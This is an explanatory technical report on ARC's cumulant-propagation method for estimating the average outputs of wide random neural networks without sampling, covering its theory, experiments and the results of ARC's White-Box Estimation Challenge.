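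In random 3-SAT, each factor indicates whether x satisfies one clause of a logical formula, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃." The average is the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause. A single clause fails on one in eight assignments, so a formula with k independent clauses would have an average of (7/8)ᵏ. But clauses that share variables are often not independent. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" can fail only when x₁ is false, and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅" can fail only when x₁ is true, so they never fail together. The share of assignments that satisfy both is 3/4, slightly below the 49/64 that independence would give.

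ARC calls its general method deduction–projection. A deduction step multiplies in the next factor exactly, and a projection step simplifies the result before it becomes too complicated. ARC's main advance was a general way to decide what the projection step should discard.

Suppose the estimator has multiplied some of the factors to get g, and the remaining factors multiply to f. It must estimate the average of f times g, so it can discard any part of g that is unlikely to affect that average. ARC treats functions as vectors and calculates the average of ffᵀ over the possible remaining factors. The eigenvalues of the result measure how strongly f tends to point in each direction. The projection step keeps the parts of g in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest discarded eigenvalue limits the error.

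The degree chosen for half-spaces leaves out fourth-degree components because each one is tiny on average. Random half-spaces have no preferred direction, so the fourth-degree components of f all have the same average squared size. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million of them, and the average squared size of f is at most 1, so each accounts for less than one part in 4.4 million. A million samples give a squared error of around one in a million, so the algorithm can drop these components and still compete with sampling.

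ARC released four sets of internal notes on these problems and said it might not write a paper for some time. The results below come from its summary.

| Random problem | Approach | Performance against sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space intersections | Low-degree polynomials | Roughly matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| 3-SAT | A general framework for symmetric random functions | Roughly matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
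| 3-SAT and some other products | Simulated random walks | Roughly matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanents with entries 0 and 1 | Deduction–projection using a different kind of symmetry | Further behind |
| Permanents with entries −1 and 1 | Terms are uncorrelated, so no special method is necessary | Matches it trivially |

Logarithmic factors matter little in practice when n is large, but the matching sampling principle doesn't allow for them if we read it literally.

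The results on permanents are weaker than they first appeared. To calculate the permanent of an n × n matrix, one multiplies n entries, no two from the same row or column, and adds up the products for all n! possible choices. In 2025, ARC listed random permanents with entries of −1 and 1 among the problems it had solved. By 2026, it had recognized that this case is trivial.

Each product is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and any two different products are uncorrelated, so their average is almost always close to zero. For a 20 × 20 matrix, always guessing zero has a typical error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while averaging a million sampled products has one of about 10⁻³. When the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC has not yet matched sampling.

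The random-walk method, written up by Winer, goes a little beyond purely random problems. It applies to functions that are sums of a small number of simple terms. The coefficients can have any size, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as their signs are random, which is not guaranteed in a trained network.

### What carried over to networks

Cumulant propagation, ARC's method for random MLPs, has the same general form. It goes through the network one layer at a time and drops terms too small to be worth computing. The 2025 version used the rule for half-spaces to set the highest order of cumulant to track, apart from some extra terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Hermite polynomials were useful again for approximating activation functions such as ReLU.

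ARC's methods for random products work when the factors and their distributions are simple and symmetric enough. Random half-spaces are symmetric when the vectors defining them are equally likely to point in any direction, but a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix can make some directions more likely than others. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for that case. It believed that, apart from some details, it could handle vectors with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, where the only special direction is that of the mean.

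The case of learned half-spaces, where training could make the vectors depend on one another in complicated ways, was also unsolved. Neyman asked whether an algorithm could learn useful advice alongside this training, or whether the problem is simple enough to need no advice. An answer would test ARC's inductive step on a problem where ARC already has a method for the random case.

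## Can a random network's average output be computed without running it?

The average output of a wide random network with only a few layers can be approximated well without running it, often with far less computation than sampling needs. Wu and colleagues do this with cumulant propagation, which follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network layer by layer, rather than individual inputs. The Alignment Research Center introduced the general idea in 2022. By its own account, it found the details that make the method accurate only after adopting the goal of beating sampling.

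### The problem

The networks are MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each:

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) …).

Here each W is an n × n matrix of weights and φ is the activation function, normally ReLU. Every weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that stops the signal from growing or fading as it passes through the layers. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The task is to estimate the average value of each output from the weights of one particular network.

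The average output over all random networks is zero, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive. But a particular network's average over inputs is usually not zero, so an estimator has to use that network's actual weights. Most existing theory of wide random networks describes how the output for a fixed input varies across networks, rather than the average output of one network across inputs.

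Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total is proportional to n²/ε².

### An example with two neurons

Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose we want the average of ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The means and variances at this step can be computed exactly. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 2, so h₁ and h₂ each have mean 1/√π, or about 0.564, and variance 1 − 1/π, or about 0.682. Their difference has mean 0, variance of about 1.363, and standard deviation of about 1.168.

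The last ReLU is harder, because its average depends on the whole distribution of h₁ − h₂ and not just on the mean and variance. The obvious shortcut is to pretend that h₁ − h₂ is Gaussian. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the estimate is

1.168/√(2π) ≈ 0.466.

Integrating over all values of x₁ and x₂ gives the true answer, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The estimate is 17% too high.

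The shortcut fails because h₁ − h₂ doesn't look much like a Gaussian. A quarter of the time, both neurons are off and the difference is exactly zero, so it takes large values more often than a Gaussian with the same variance would.

Cumulants measure this kind of departure. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance. For several variables, the cumulants are defined by splitting the average of a product into contributions from every possible grouping. With two variables there are two groupings:

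E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y],

so κ[X, Y] is the covariance. With three variables there are five groupings, and κ[X, Y, Z] is whatever remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third onward is zero.

In the example, the third cumulant of h₁ − h₂ is zero by symmetry, and the fourth is about 2.24. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.466 to 0.442. The next corrections, which involve the sixth cumulant and the square of the fourth, lower it to about 0.428. The estimate improves slowly because two neurons are too few for their combination to be close to Gaussian.

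Greater width makes the estimate much more accurate. If the last neuron received the sum of 128 independent copies of h₁ − h₂, divided by √128 to keep the variance the same, the fourth cumulant would be 128 times smaller, and the plain Gaussian estimate would be off by only about 0.04%. Neurons in a real network aren't independent because they share inputs, but the same effect explains why the method works best on wide networks.

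### Passing cumulants through a layer

The algorithm has a setting K, the highest order of cumulant that it tracks in full. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0. It then updates them at each matrix multiplication and activation function, and returns the means at the output.

The matrix step is exact. If the activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then after multiplication by W they have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants form an n × n × n table, and the algorithm multiplies it by W along each of its three directions. This is simple but takes a lot of computation. For 256 neurons, the table has about 17 million entries, and the multiplication takes on the order of n⁴ operations, or about 4 billion.

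The activation step needs an approximation. Let Z be the total entering a neuron, with mean μ and variance σ², and let Y be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Then the neuron's average output is

E[φ(Z)] = a₀ + a₃κ₃/3! + a₄κ₄/4! + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z. The first term, a₀, is the answer for the Gaussian. The others correct for the ways in which Z differs from it.

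The numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the *Hermite coefficients* of the activation function. They come from writing φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials:

φ(z) = Σ aₖ (σᵏ/k!) Heₖ((z − μ)/σ).

The coefficient aₖ is also the k-th derivative of E[φ(Y)] with respect to μ, so it measures how the Gaussian average responds when the mean shifts. For ReLU, aₖ has an exact formula. For example, when μ = 0, a₀ = σ/√(2π), a₁ = 1/2 and a₄ = −1/(σ³√(2π)). In the two-neuron example, a₄ is about −0.251, so the fourth-order correction is −0.251 × 2.24/24, or about −0.023.

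The next layer also needs the covariances between neurons. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = aₖ⁽ⁱ⁾aₖ⁽ʲ⁾ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ/k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Two different neurons in a wide random network have a covariance of about 1/√n, so terms with higher powers of the covariance are much smaller. In the first layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, the second term is typically about 2% of the first. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps only the first term. For ReLU, a₁ is the probability that the Gaussian version of the neuron is on, so the algorithm multiplies the old covariance by the two neurons' probabilities of being on.

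Wu and colleagues generalize this rule to cumulants of any order. Their formula is a sum over diagrams, each of which is one way of linking the neurons through the cumulants of the previous step. Physicists use similar diagrams for systems of many interacting particles. The algorithm uses K to determine which diagrams are large enough to keep.

### Neurons paired with themselves

Cutting off the sum works for two different neurons but not for one neuron paired with itself. The covariance of Zᵢ with itself is its variance, which stays about the same size however wide the network is, so the later terms never become negligible.

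In the two-neuron example, the first term puts the variance of h₁ at ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5, when the true figure is 0.682. That error would be just as large in a network with a million neurons per layer. (If we used 0.5 in the example, the final answer would come out as 0.399, which is correct. The two errors happen to cancel there, but there is no reason to expect this in general.)

For the variance, there is an easy way around the problem. It equals E[h₁²] − E[h₁]², and both averages are one-dimensional integrals that can be worked out exactly for a Gaussian. The algorithm extends this trick to higher orders by taking Hermite expansions of φ², φ³ and so on, as well as φ itself. These give it *power cumulants*, such as the covariance between hᵢ² and hⱼ, in which no neuron appears twice. It then converts them to ordinary cumulants with formulas like

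κ[hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ] = Cov[hᵢ², hⱼ] − 2E[hᵢ]Cov[hᵢ, hⱼ].

A related problem arises when K is odd, because cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times are unusually large. With K = 3, the target mean squared error is around 1/n³. A fourth-order cumulant of four different neurons has a typical square of 1/n³, which is small enough to drop. But if two neurons each appear twice, the typical square is 1/n², which is too large to drop.

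Only the total over these pairs matters at this level of accuracy, because the next layer's weights are random and favor no direction. So for odd K, instead of tracking every pair separately, the algorithm tracks one extra number, the *full trace* of the cumulants of order K + 1. When K = 1, this is the sum of the neurons' variances.

Wu and colleagues tested whether these two adjustments were necessary by removing both. Without them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. This is good evidence that the 2022 idea of propagating cumulants would not have been enough without the mathematical analysis.

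Others had come close to the K = 2 version. In 1999, Frey and Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other activation functions. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues explained how to use Hermite expansions to apply cumulant propagation to MLPs, but implemented and analyzed only the version with means and covariances. Wright and colleagues published the covariance formula above in 2024. The 2026 paper adds a working algorithm for higher orders and an analysis of its error on wide random networks.

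### Avoiding the largest table

The matrix step for the highest-order cumulants takes up most of the computation. The *factorized* version of the algorithm gives the same estimate with less computation because it never writes out the table of those cumulants.

With K = 3, it stores three matrices A, B and C instead of an n × n × n table. An entry of the table is a sum of products,

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₛ AᵢₛBⱼₛCₖₛ,

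averaged over the possible orders of i, j and k. To multiply the table by W in all three directions, one only has to compute WA, WB and WC. If the matrices have a number of columns proportional to n, this takes about n³ operations instead of n⁴.

The third-order cumulants have this compact form because the inputs have none, and the ones that an activation function creates are built mostly from products of covariances, which are already matrices. But every layer creates more of them, adding 6n columns, so there are about 24n by the fourth layer. Each layer therefore takes more computation than the last, and the total grows with the square of the depth, while the basic version's total grows only in proportion to depth.

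The largest terms in the cost of each version, in FLOPs, are as follows.

| K | What the algorithm tracks | Basic cost | Factorized cost | Squared error as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, plus the total variance | 4n²L | Same | 1/n |
| 2 | Means and covariances | 7n³L | Same | 1/n² |
| 3 | All cumulants up to third order, plus one fourth-order total | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² | 1/n³ |
| 4 | All cumulants up to fourth order | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² | 1/n⁴ |

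With K = 1, the estimate takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Going from K = 2 to the factorized version of K = 3 is especially worthwhile on wide networks, because the computation is still proportional to n³ while the error falls by another factor of n. By these terms alone, factorizing K = 3 saves computation once the width is more than about 13 times the number of hidden layers.

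An *augmented* version also tracks a small part of the next order of cumulants, which takes some extra computation but reduces the error.

### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's two main theorems concern networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width n tends to infinity. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The theorems allow ε to depend on n, but not to shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

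- **Theorem 5.1.** There is an estimation procedure that takes the weights and ε, has a mean squared error of O(ε²) for each output, and runs in time O(n²/ε²).
- **Theorem 5.2.** If ε² is also O(1/n²), the procedure can run in time O(n/ε²).

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The first theorem therefore implies that the basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. The second implies that the factorized algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required accuracy is high enough. For 256 neurons per layer, that accuracy is roughly what 65,000 or more samples would give, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

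The guarantees understate the algorithm's advantage over sampling at some levels of accuracy. With K = 3, the basic algorithm takes about n⁴ operations and has a squared error of about 1/n³. Sampling would need about n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in all, so the algorithm is about n times faster. But K must be a whole number, so a squared error just below 1/n² also requires K = 3, and sampling could reach that error in about n⁴ operations too. The theorem has to cover every level of accuracy, so it gives the less favorable figure.

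Both theorems concern error averaged over random weights, so an unlucky draw, or weights chosen adversarially, could produce a much larger error. The theorems also don't cover ReLU, which most of the experiments use, because it isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs would extend to general activation functions with more effort, but the error from cutting off an infinite Hermite expansion still has to be bounded. The most important restriction is the fixed depth. For any given number of layers, the algorithm wins once the width is large enough, but the theorems don't give that width.

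### Results on actual networks

To test realistic widths, Wu and colleagues used ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. For each setting, they averaged the error over all outputs and five random networks, then divided it by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N inputs gives a normalized error of exactly 1/N.

The headline result is for 256 neurons per layer and 4 hidden layers. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. The advantage was larger in shallower networks and smaller in deeper ones:

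| Hidden layers (width 256) | Factorized versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

With only one hidden layer the estimate is exact, because the totals entering the neurons really are Gaussian.

Plain sampling is a weak baseline, so the paper also includes quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. This improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did on the shallower networks.

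The error also fell with width at the predicted rate of 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough. The algorithm did badly on narrow networks, and tracking more cumulants could make it worse. On some narrow, deep networks, its error was more than ten times that of a single random sample. This fits the two-neuron example, in which each correction helped only a little. When the distributions are far from Gaussian, the next correction may not help.

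The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. The tanh networks needed biases (added constants) because without them the average output is always zero by symmetry. For both functions, the algorithm computes the Hermite coefficients by evaluating the activation function at 100 chosen points and combining the results, which makes it less clear whether the method counts as mechanistic. The paper admits that this step is arguably not "sample-free," but it involves one function of one variable and never runs the network.

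### The problem with depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

c_K(L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K is a constant that depends only on K. They base this on a rough analysis rather than a proof. In their tests at width 256, the error did grow roughly in proportion to Lᴷ for the deeper networks.

If the conjecture is right, the bound depends on the ratio of depth to width. Doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4, and the width must also double to undo the increase. By contrast, sampling has a relative error of 1/N at any depth.

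The extra compute needed by the factorized version makes this worse. With K = 4, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the algorithm's compute but only doubles the compute per sample. Together with the 16-fold increase in error, this should reduce the advantage over sampling by a factor of about 30. An advantage of between 10 and 100 at 4 layers would then become something between a clear loss and a small gain at 8 layers, which is consistent with the measured loss at K = 4.

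Nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. In that case L/n doesn't shrink as the network gets larger, so the problem doesn't get easier. The paper states a belief that some sample-free algorithm has an error that doesn't grow with depth, but it doesn't give one. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the matching sampling principle, which covers networks of any depth.

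### Rare events

ARC is mainly interested in outputs too rare to show up in samples. To test such cases, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3, which varied widely between networks. They used 205 random networks with 256 neurons per layer and grouped them by this probability.

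The factorized algorithm with K = 3 used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs becomes useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴, because it usually finds no events and returns zero, but occasionally finds one and returns a value far too high. For a probability 100 times lower, its typical error is about ten times the probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. At that probability, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30%.

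An alternative that takes little computation is to sample the network, measure the mean and variance of the input to the last function, and compute the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Cumulant propagation beat this too, as well as a stronger version that also measured the third cumulant from samples and used it to correct the Gaussian. So accounting for the third cumulant improves the estimate, and computing it from the weights is more accurate than measuring it from samples with the same amount of computation.

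The advantage lasted down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. This improves on sampling, but it is still far from the 10⁻¹⁸ in Neyman's example. The event is also about as easy to estimate as a rare event can be, since it is the tail of a single number whose distribution is close to Gaussian. A catastrophe that required several unusual conditions to coincide might barely affect the first three cumulants.

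### Training on the estimate

An estimate that a smooth formula calculates from the weights has a gradient, so researchers can use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They tried it on *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher.

The teacher was a random network with 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the student had 4 hidden layers of 8. Both had 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. To estimate it without samples, the researchers stacked the two networks into one larger network that received the same input twice. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 then gave the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, the loss follows from

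E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs takes about as much computation per step as *mechanistic distillation*. Both methods ran for 256 steps, each with its own tuned learning rate. The student learned to imitate the teacher either way, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient.

The paper suggests two reasons. The first is that the error guarantees apply only to random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as training begins. The second is that errors from random batches tend to cancel over many steps, while the mechanistic estimate, which has no randomness, can be off in the same direction every time. A third reason, which follows from the other experiments, is that cumulant propagation is weakest at widths of 8 and 16.

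The experiment shows that training without samples is possible on a very small problem. It doesn't test the safety benefit ARC hopes for, because the distillation loss contained no rare, dangerous event for the student to avoid.

### FLOPs and actual time

All the comparisons so far count FLOPs. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. On Nvidia B200 chips, it was still faster for networks with 2 hidden layers, but it generally did worse than the FLOP counts suggest.

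Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to their code. The algorithm spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which they wrote in plain Python without optimizing them. It also repeats work. Cumulants don't depend on the order of the neurons, so a fourth-order table contains up to 24 copies of the same number, and the current program calculates every copy. The published FLOP counts leave out this repetition, so for the matrix step on a full fourth-order table they include only about 5 of every 32 operations the program performs.

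The adjustment is reasonable for judging the method, since better software could avoid the repeated work. But some of the measured advantage depends on software that nobody had written when the paper came out. Sampling needs no such adjustment because it consists almost entirely of ordinary matrix multiplications, which graphics chips already do very efficiently.

### Where the method applies

The inputs must come from a distribution with a known formula. Gaussian inputs are especially convenient because all their cumulants above the second are zero. ARC has not worked out how to start from a collection of real examples, such as photographs or sentences, whose distribution nobody can write down.

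The choice of what to estimate is more flexible. If a loss depends only on the network's output and has a simple formula, the algorithm can treat it as one more activation function. A loss that also depends on the input takes more work, as in the distillation experiment.

The weights must also be random, since training can make the dropped cumulants matter. These cumulants could also matter if the weights were random but not independent or not Gaussian, and Wu and colleagues list both cases as open. High accuracy is hard to reach on narrow networks because the dropped cumulants shrink as width grows. On a network of fixed width, the only option is to raise K, which quickly increases the compute needed and may not improve the estimate.

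For wide random MLPs, the problem is now defined precisely enough for anyone to attempt, and ARC has since launched an open contest to improve on its algorithms.

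## Did the method hold up in an open contest?

ARC's method has done badly on deep networks in an open contest and well on wide, shallow ones. In the first prize round, the best published entries mostly ran the network on well-chosen inputs, and cumulant propagation on its own did worse than plain sampling. In the second round, which used wider, shallower networks, cumulant propagation was well ahead in early scores. Neither round had official results by early October 2026, so the evidence comes from public leaderboards and what participants chose to publish.

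### The task and the scoring

ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. ARC said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, so the contest tests one of its predictions.

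According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the prizes total more than $150,000, with $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Most of the money goes to the best scores. Another $30,000 is for algorithmic contributions, which AIcrowd defines as those that most advance ARC's research on mechanistic estimation. The rules encourage entrants to use large language models (LLMs), and several entrants had one write all their code.

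The organizers changed the shape of the networks from round to round:

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Budget per network (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline test by Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Various |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The reference answers come from running it on roughly a billion inputs, about 15,000 times as many.

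For each network, the score is

squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used),

and lower is better. A program with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses half the budget scores 10⁻⁷. Under this rule, a plain sampler gains nothing by drawing more samples, because doubling the samples halves the error and doubles the multiplier. Its score stays the same as long as it uses at least a tenth of the budget. In Phase 1 that score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a convenient standard for the other entries.

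To decide the prizes, AIcrowd reruns entries on networks that the entrants have not seen instead of using the public leaderboard. This should expose programs that fit the public networks too closely.

### What worked on deep networks

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Most of the detail comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey that a participant, jamesrahenry, prepared with LLM help before any results on unseen networks were available. It covers only entries whose creators published something, a small and probably unrepresentative group. The survey's first version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one entrant who checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

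Several of the strongest published entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread points. The contest networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. An entrant can therefore average over input length exactly and only has to choose directions.

One good choice is a Kerdock set. It combines 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and includes the opposite of each direction, for a total of 66,048 points. Directions from different groups have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, so no two are close together. For any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over these points equals the average over the whole sphere. The even spacing also reduces the error for ReLU networks, even though they aren't polynomials.

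skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with this approach, 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The same points work for every network, so choosing them requires no analysis of the weights. There may be little left to gain from fixed points. jamesrahenry describes a computer-checked proof by another entrant, kaileh57, for an idealized, infinitely wide version of the Phase 1 networks. It shows that no fixed set of the same size, with nonnegative weights on its points, can improve on the Kerdock set by more than about 0.02%.

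These gains came partly from the contest's use of Gaussian inputs. An evenly spread set of directions is a good substitute for such inputs because a Gaussian, unlike the text people send to a chatbot, favors no direction. But cumulant propagation also benefits from Gaussian inputs, so they don't explain why it lost.

Some entrants turned to sampling after trying an analytic approach. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant describes switching from an estimator that propagated means and covariances to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

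### Why cumulant propagation lost

*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), by the participant hyojun_kwon, contains the clearest test of ARC's own algorithm. The version that tracks third-order cumulants had a squared error of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with 4 layers and about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 32 layers. The 32-layer error was nearly 300 times the 4-layer error and about 130 times that of plain sampling with the full Phase 1 budget.

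*A technique census of Phase 1* summarizes kwon's results as a gain that fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. The 1.3-fold gain is probably over a simpler analytic method. It can't be over sampling with the full budget, which was far more accurate than kwon's method. Tracking fourth-order cumulants didn't fix the decline with depth, because the program ran out of memory on the deeper networks.

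Team Puffi's results suggest that kwon's error figure at depth 32 may be too high. The team compared a modified algorithm with ARC's third-order method on 30 new networks, and its figures imply an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for ARC's method, a seventh of kwon's. The difference could come from the implementation or from a few unusually difficult networks. But even the lower error is about 18 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. The third-order method would also have exceeded that budget, since its compute formula gives almost twice the Phase 1 limit.

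Kwon's explanation is that an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at about the same size, and each layer adds a new error, so the total builds up over 32 layers. Adjusting one part of the calculation may not help, because errors from different layers partly cancel. James Henry (jamesrahenry) found this cancellation in his own entry, *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (2026). Another participant, trim_qewas, replaced the estimated variances in an analytic method with the true ones, and the final answer became 8.5 times worse.

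Team Puffi had more success by changing what the algorithm keeps from each layer. Cipo presents the method for the team in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*. At each layer, the method rebuilds approximate fourth-order cumulants from at most four patterns in the covariances, so it doesn't have to store the full set. According to jamesrahenry, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order one, and it used about half the contest budget. The fourth-order method would have needed about a hundred times the budget.

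Team Puffi's entry seems to be the most accurate published Phase 1 entry that ran no samples, but its error was 7.9 times that of a Kerdock set on the same networks. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team acknowledges that the entry did not do well and includes "some fitting." The team chose some coefficients by fitting them to 160 public networks, so the estimates did not come entirely from analyzing the weights.

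Replacing theory with machine learning did not solve the problem either. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, by keenanpepper, trained a model on about half a million example networks to predict how the averages change from layer to layer. The model runs no samples on the network it analyzes, but its error was more than five times that of Team Puffi's mechanistic entry.

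### Analytic estimates as helpers

Several entrants used cumulant methods to correct a sampled estimate. Suppose a random sample happens to make a middle layer more active than it is on average. The sampled output will probably be off in a related way, and an analytic estimate of the middle layer's true average can reveal this. The corrected estimate is

Ȳ − β(X̄ − m),

where Ȳ is the sampled average of the output, X̄ is the sampled average of the middle layer, m is the analytic estimate of the middle layer's average, and β describes how changes in the middle layer affect the output. Statisticians call this a control variate.

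Kwon applied the correction at layer 6, where it reduced the variance of the sampled estimate by a factor of about 2.4. The whole entry scored about twice as well as plain sampling. Later layers predict the output better, but the analytic estimate m is less accurate there, and any error in m directly causes error in the answer.

The participant mliston explored this tradeoff in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* and placed the correction at layer 22, at 60% strength. In a test reported by jamesrahenry, a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the error when m was almost exact, and corrections at later layers removed more. But when the means came from the analytic method, moving to later layers made the result worse. Better mechanistic estimates would therefore improve the hybrids too, even if the estimates were never accurate enough to win alone.

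*The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes Team Puffi's best-scoring entry, which combined Kerdock points with an analytic correction at layer 9. The correction reduced the final error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). The full entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling, so most of the improvement came from the choice of points and running the network efficiently.

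| Phase 1 entry | Method | Public score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, hybrid | Kerdock points and an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Kerdock points | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| kwon | Random samples and an analytic correction | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 times better |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Modified cumulant propagation | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
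| keenanpepper | Learned propagation | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times worse |

This table omits the top entry on the final public leaderboard because its creator, ednacob, had not explained how it works. It scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling. Its error was also too low for kaileh57's limit on fixed points to explain, although that limit assumes infinite width. The entry could use a mechanistic method, adaptive sampling or something else.

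There are reasons to wait for the rerun before trusting the top scores. Two entries ahead of ednacob's disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard. mliston disclosed that another of his submissions had benefited from a bug that undercounted its FLOPs. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same compute on every private network but different amounts on the public ones, and asked whether the rules allowed overfitting.

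### Depth and width

Phase 1 tested cumulant propagation under conditions where its own theory predicts larger errors. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound on the method's relative error that is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width. This ratio was 1/64 in their headline test and 1/8 in Phase 1, so with K = 3 the bound is 8³, or 512, times larger.

Plain sampling has no such problem. Its absolute error even fell as the contest networks got deeper, from about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the warm-up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1, because deeper networks of this kind have outputs that vary less from one input to the next.

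The warm-up fits this account. Its networks had a ratio of 1/32, and the best entries appeared to combine variants of ARC's third-order method with learned networks that took the cumulants as inputs.

The ratio doesn't determine the winner by itself, because the amount of sampling also matters. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic estimate with plain sampling at equal compute, across five widths and seven depths. The sampler could afford only about 2n runs, or 512 at width 256. On networks of the Phase 1 shape, the two methods were about equally accurate, with an error ratio of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.38. The analytic estimate kept its advantage to greater depths on wider networks:

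| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up |
|---|---|
| 64 | Below 24 |
| 128 | About 24 |
| 256 | About 32 |
| 512 | Between 32 and 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

The conjectured bound roughly explains this pattern. Suppose the analytic estimate tracks means and covariances, as its compute suggests, so that K = 2. If its relative error is c(L/n)² and sampling's is 1/(2n), they are equal when

L = √(n/(2c)).

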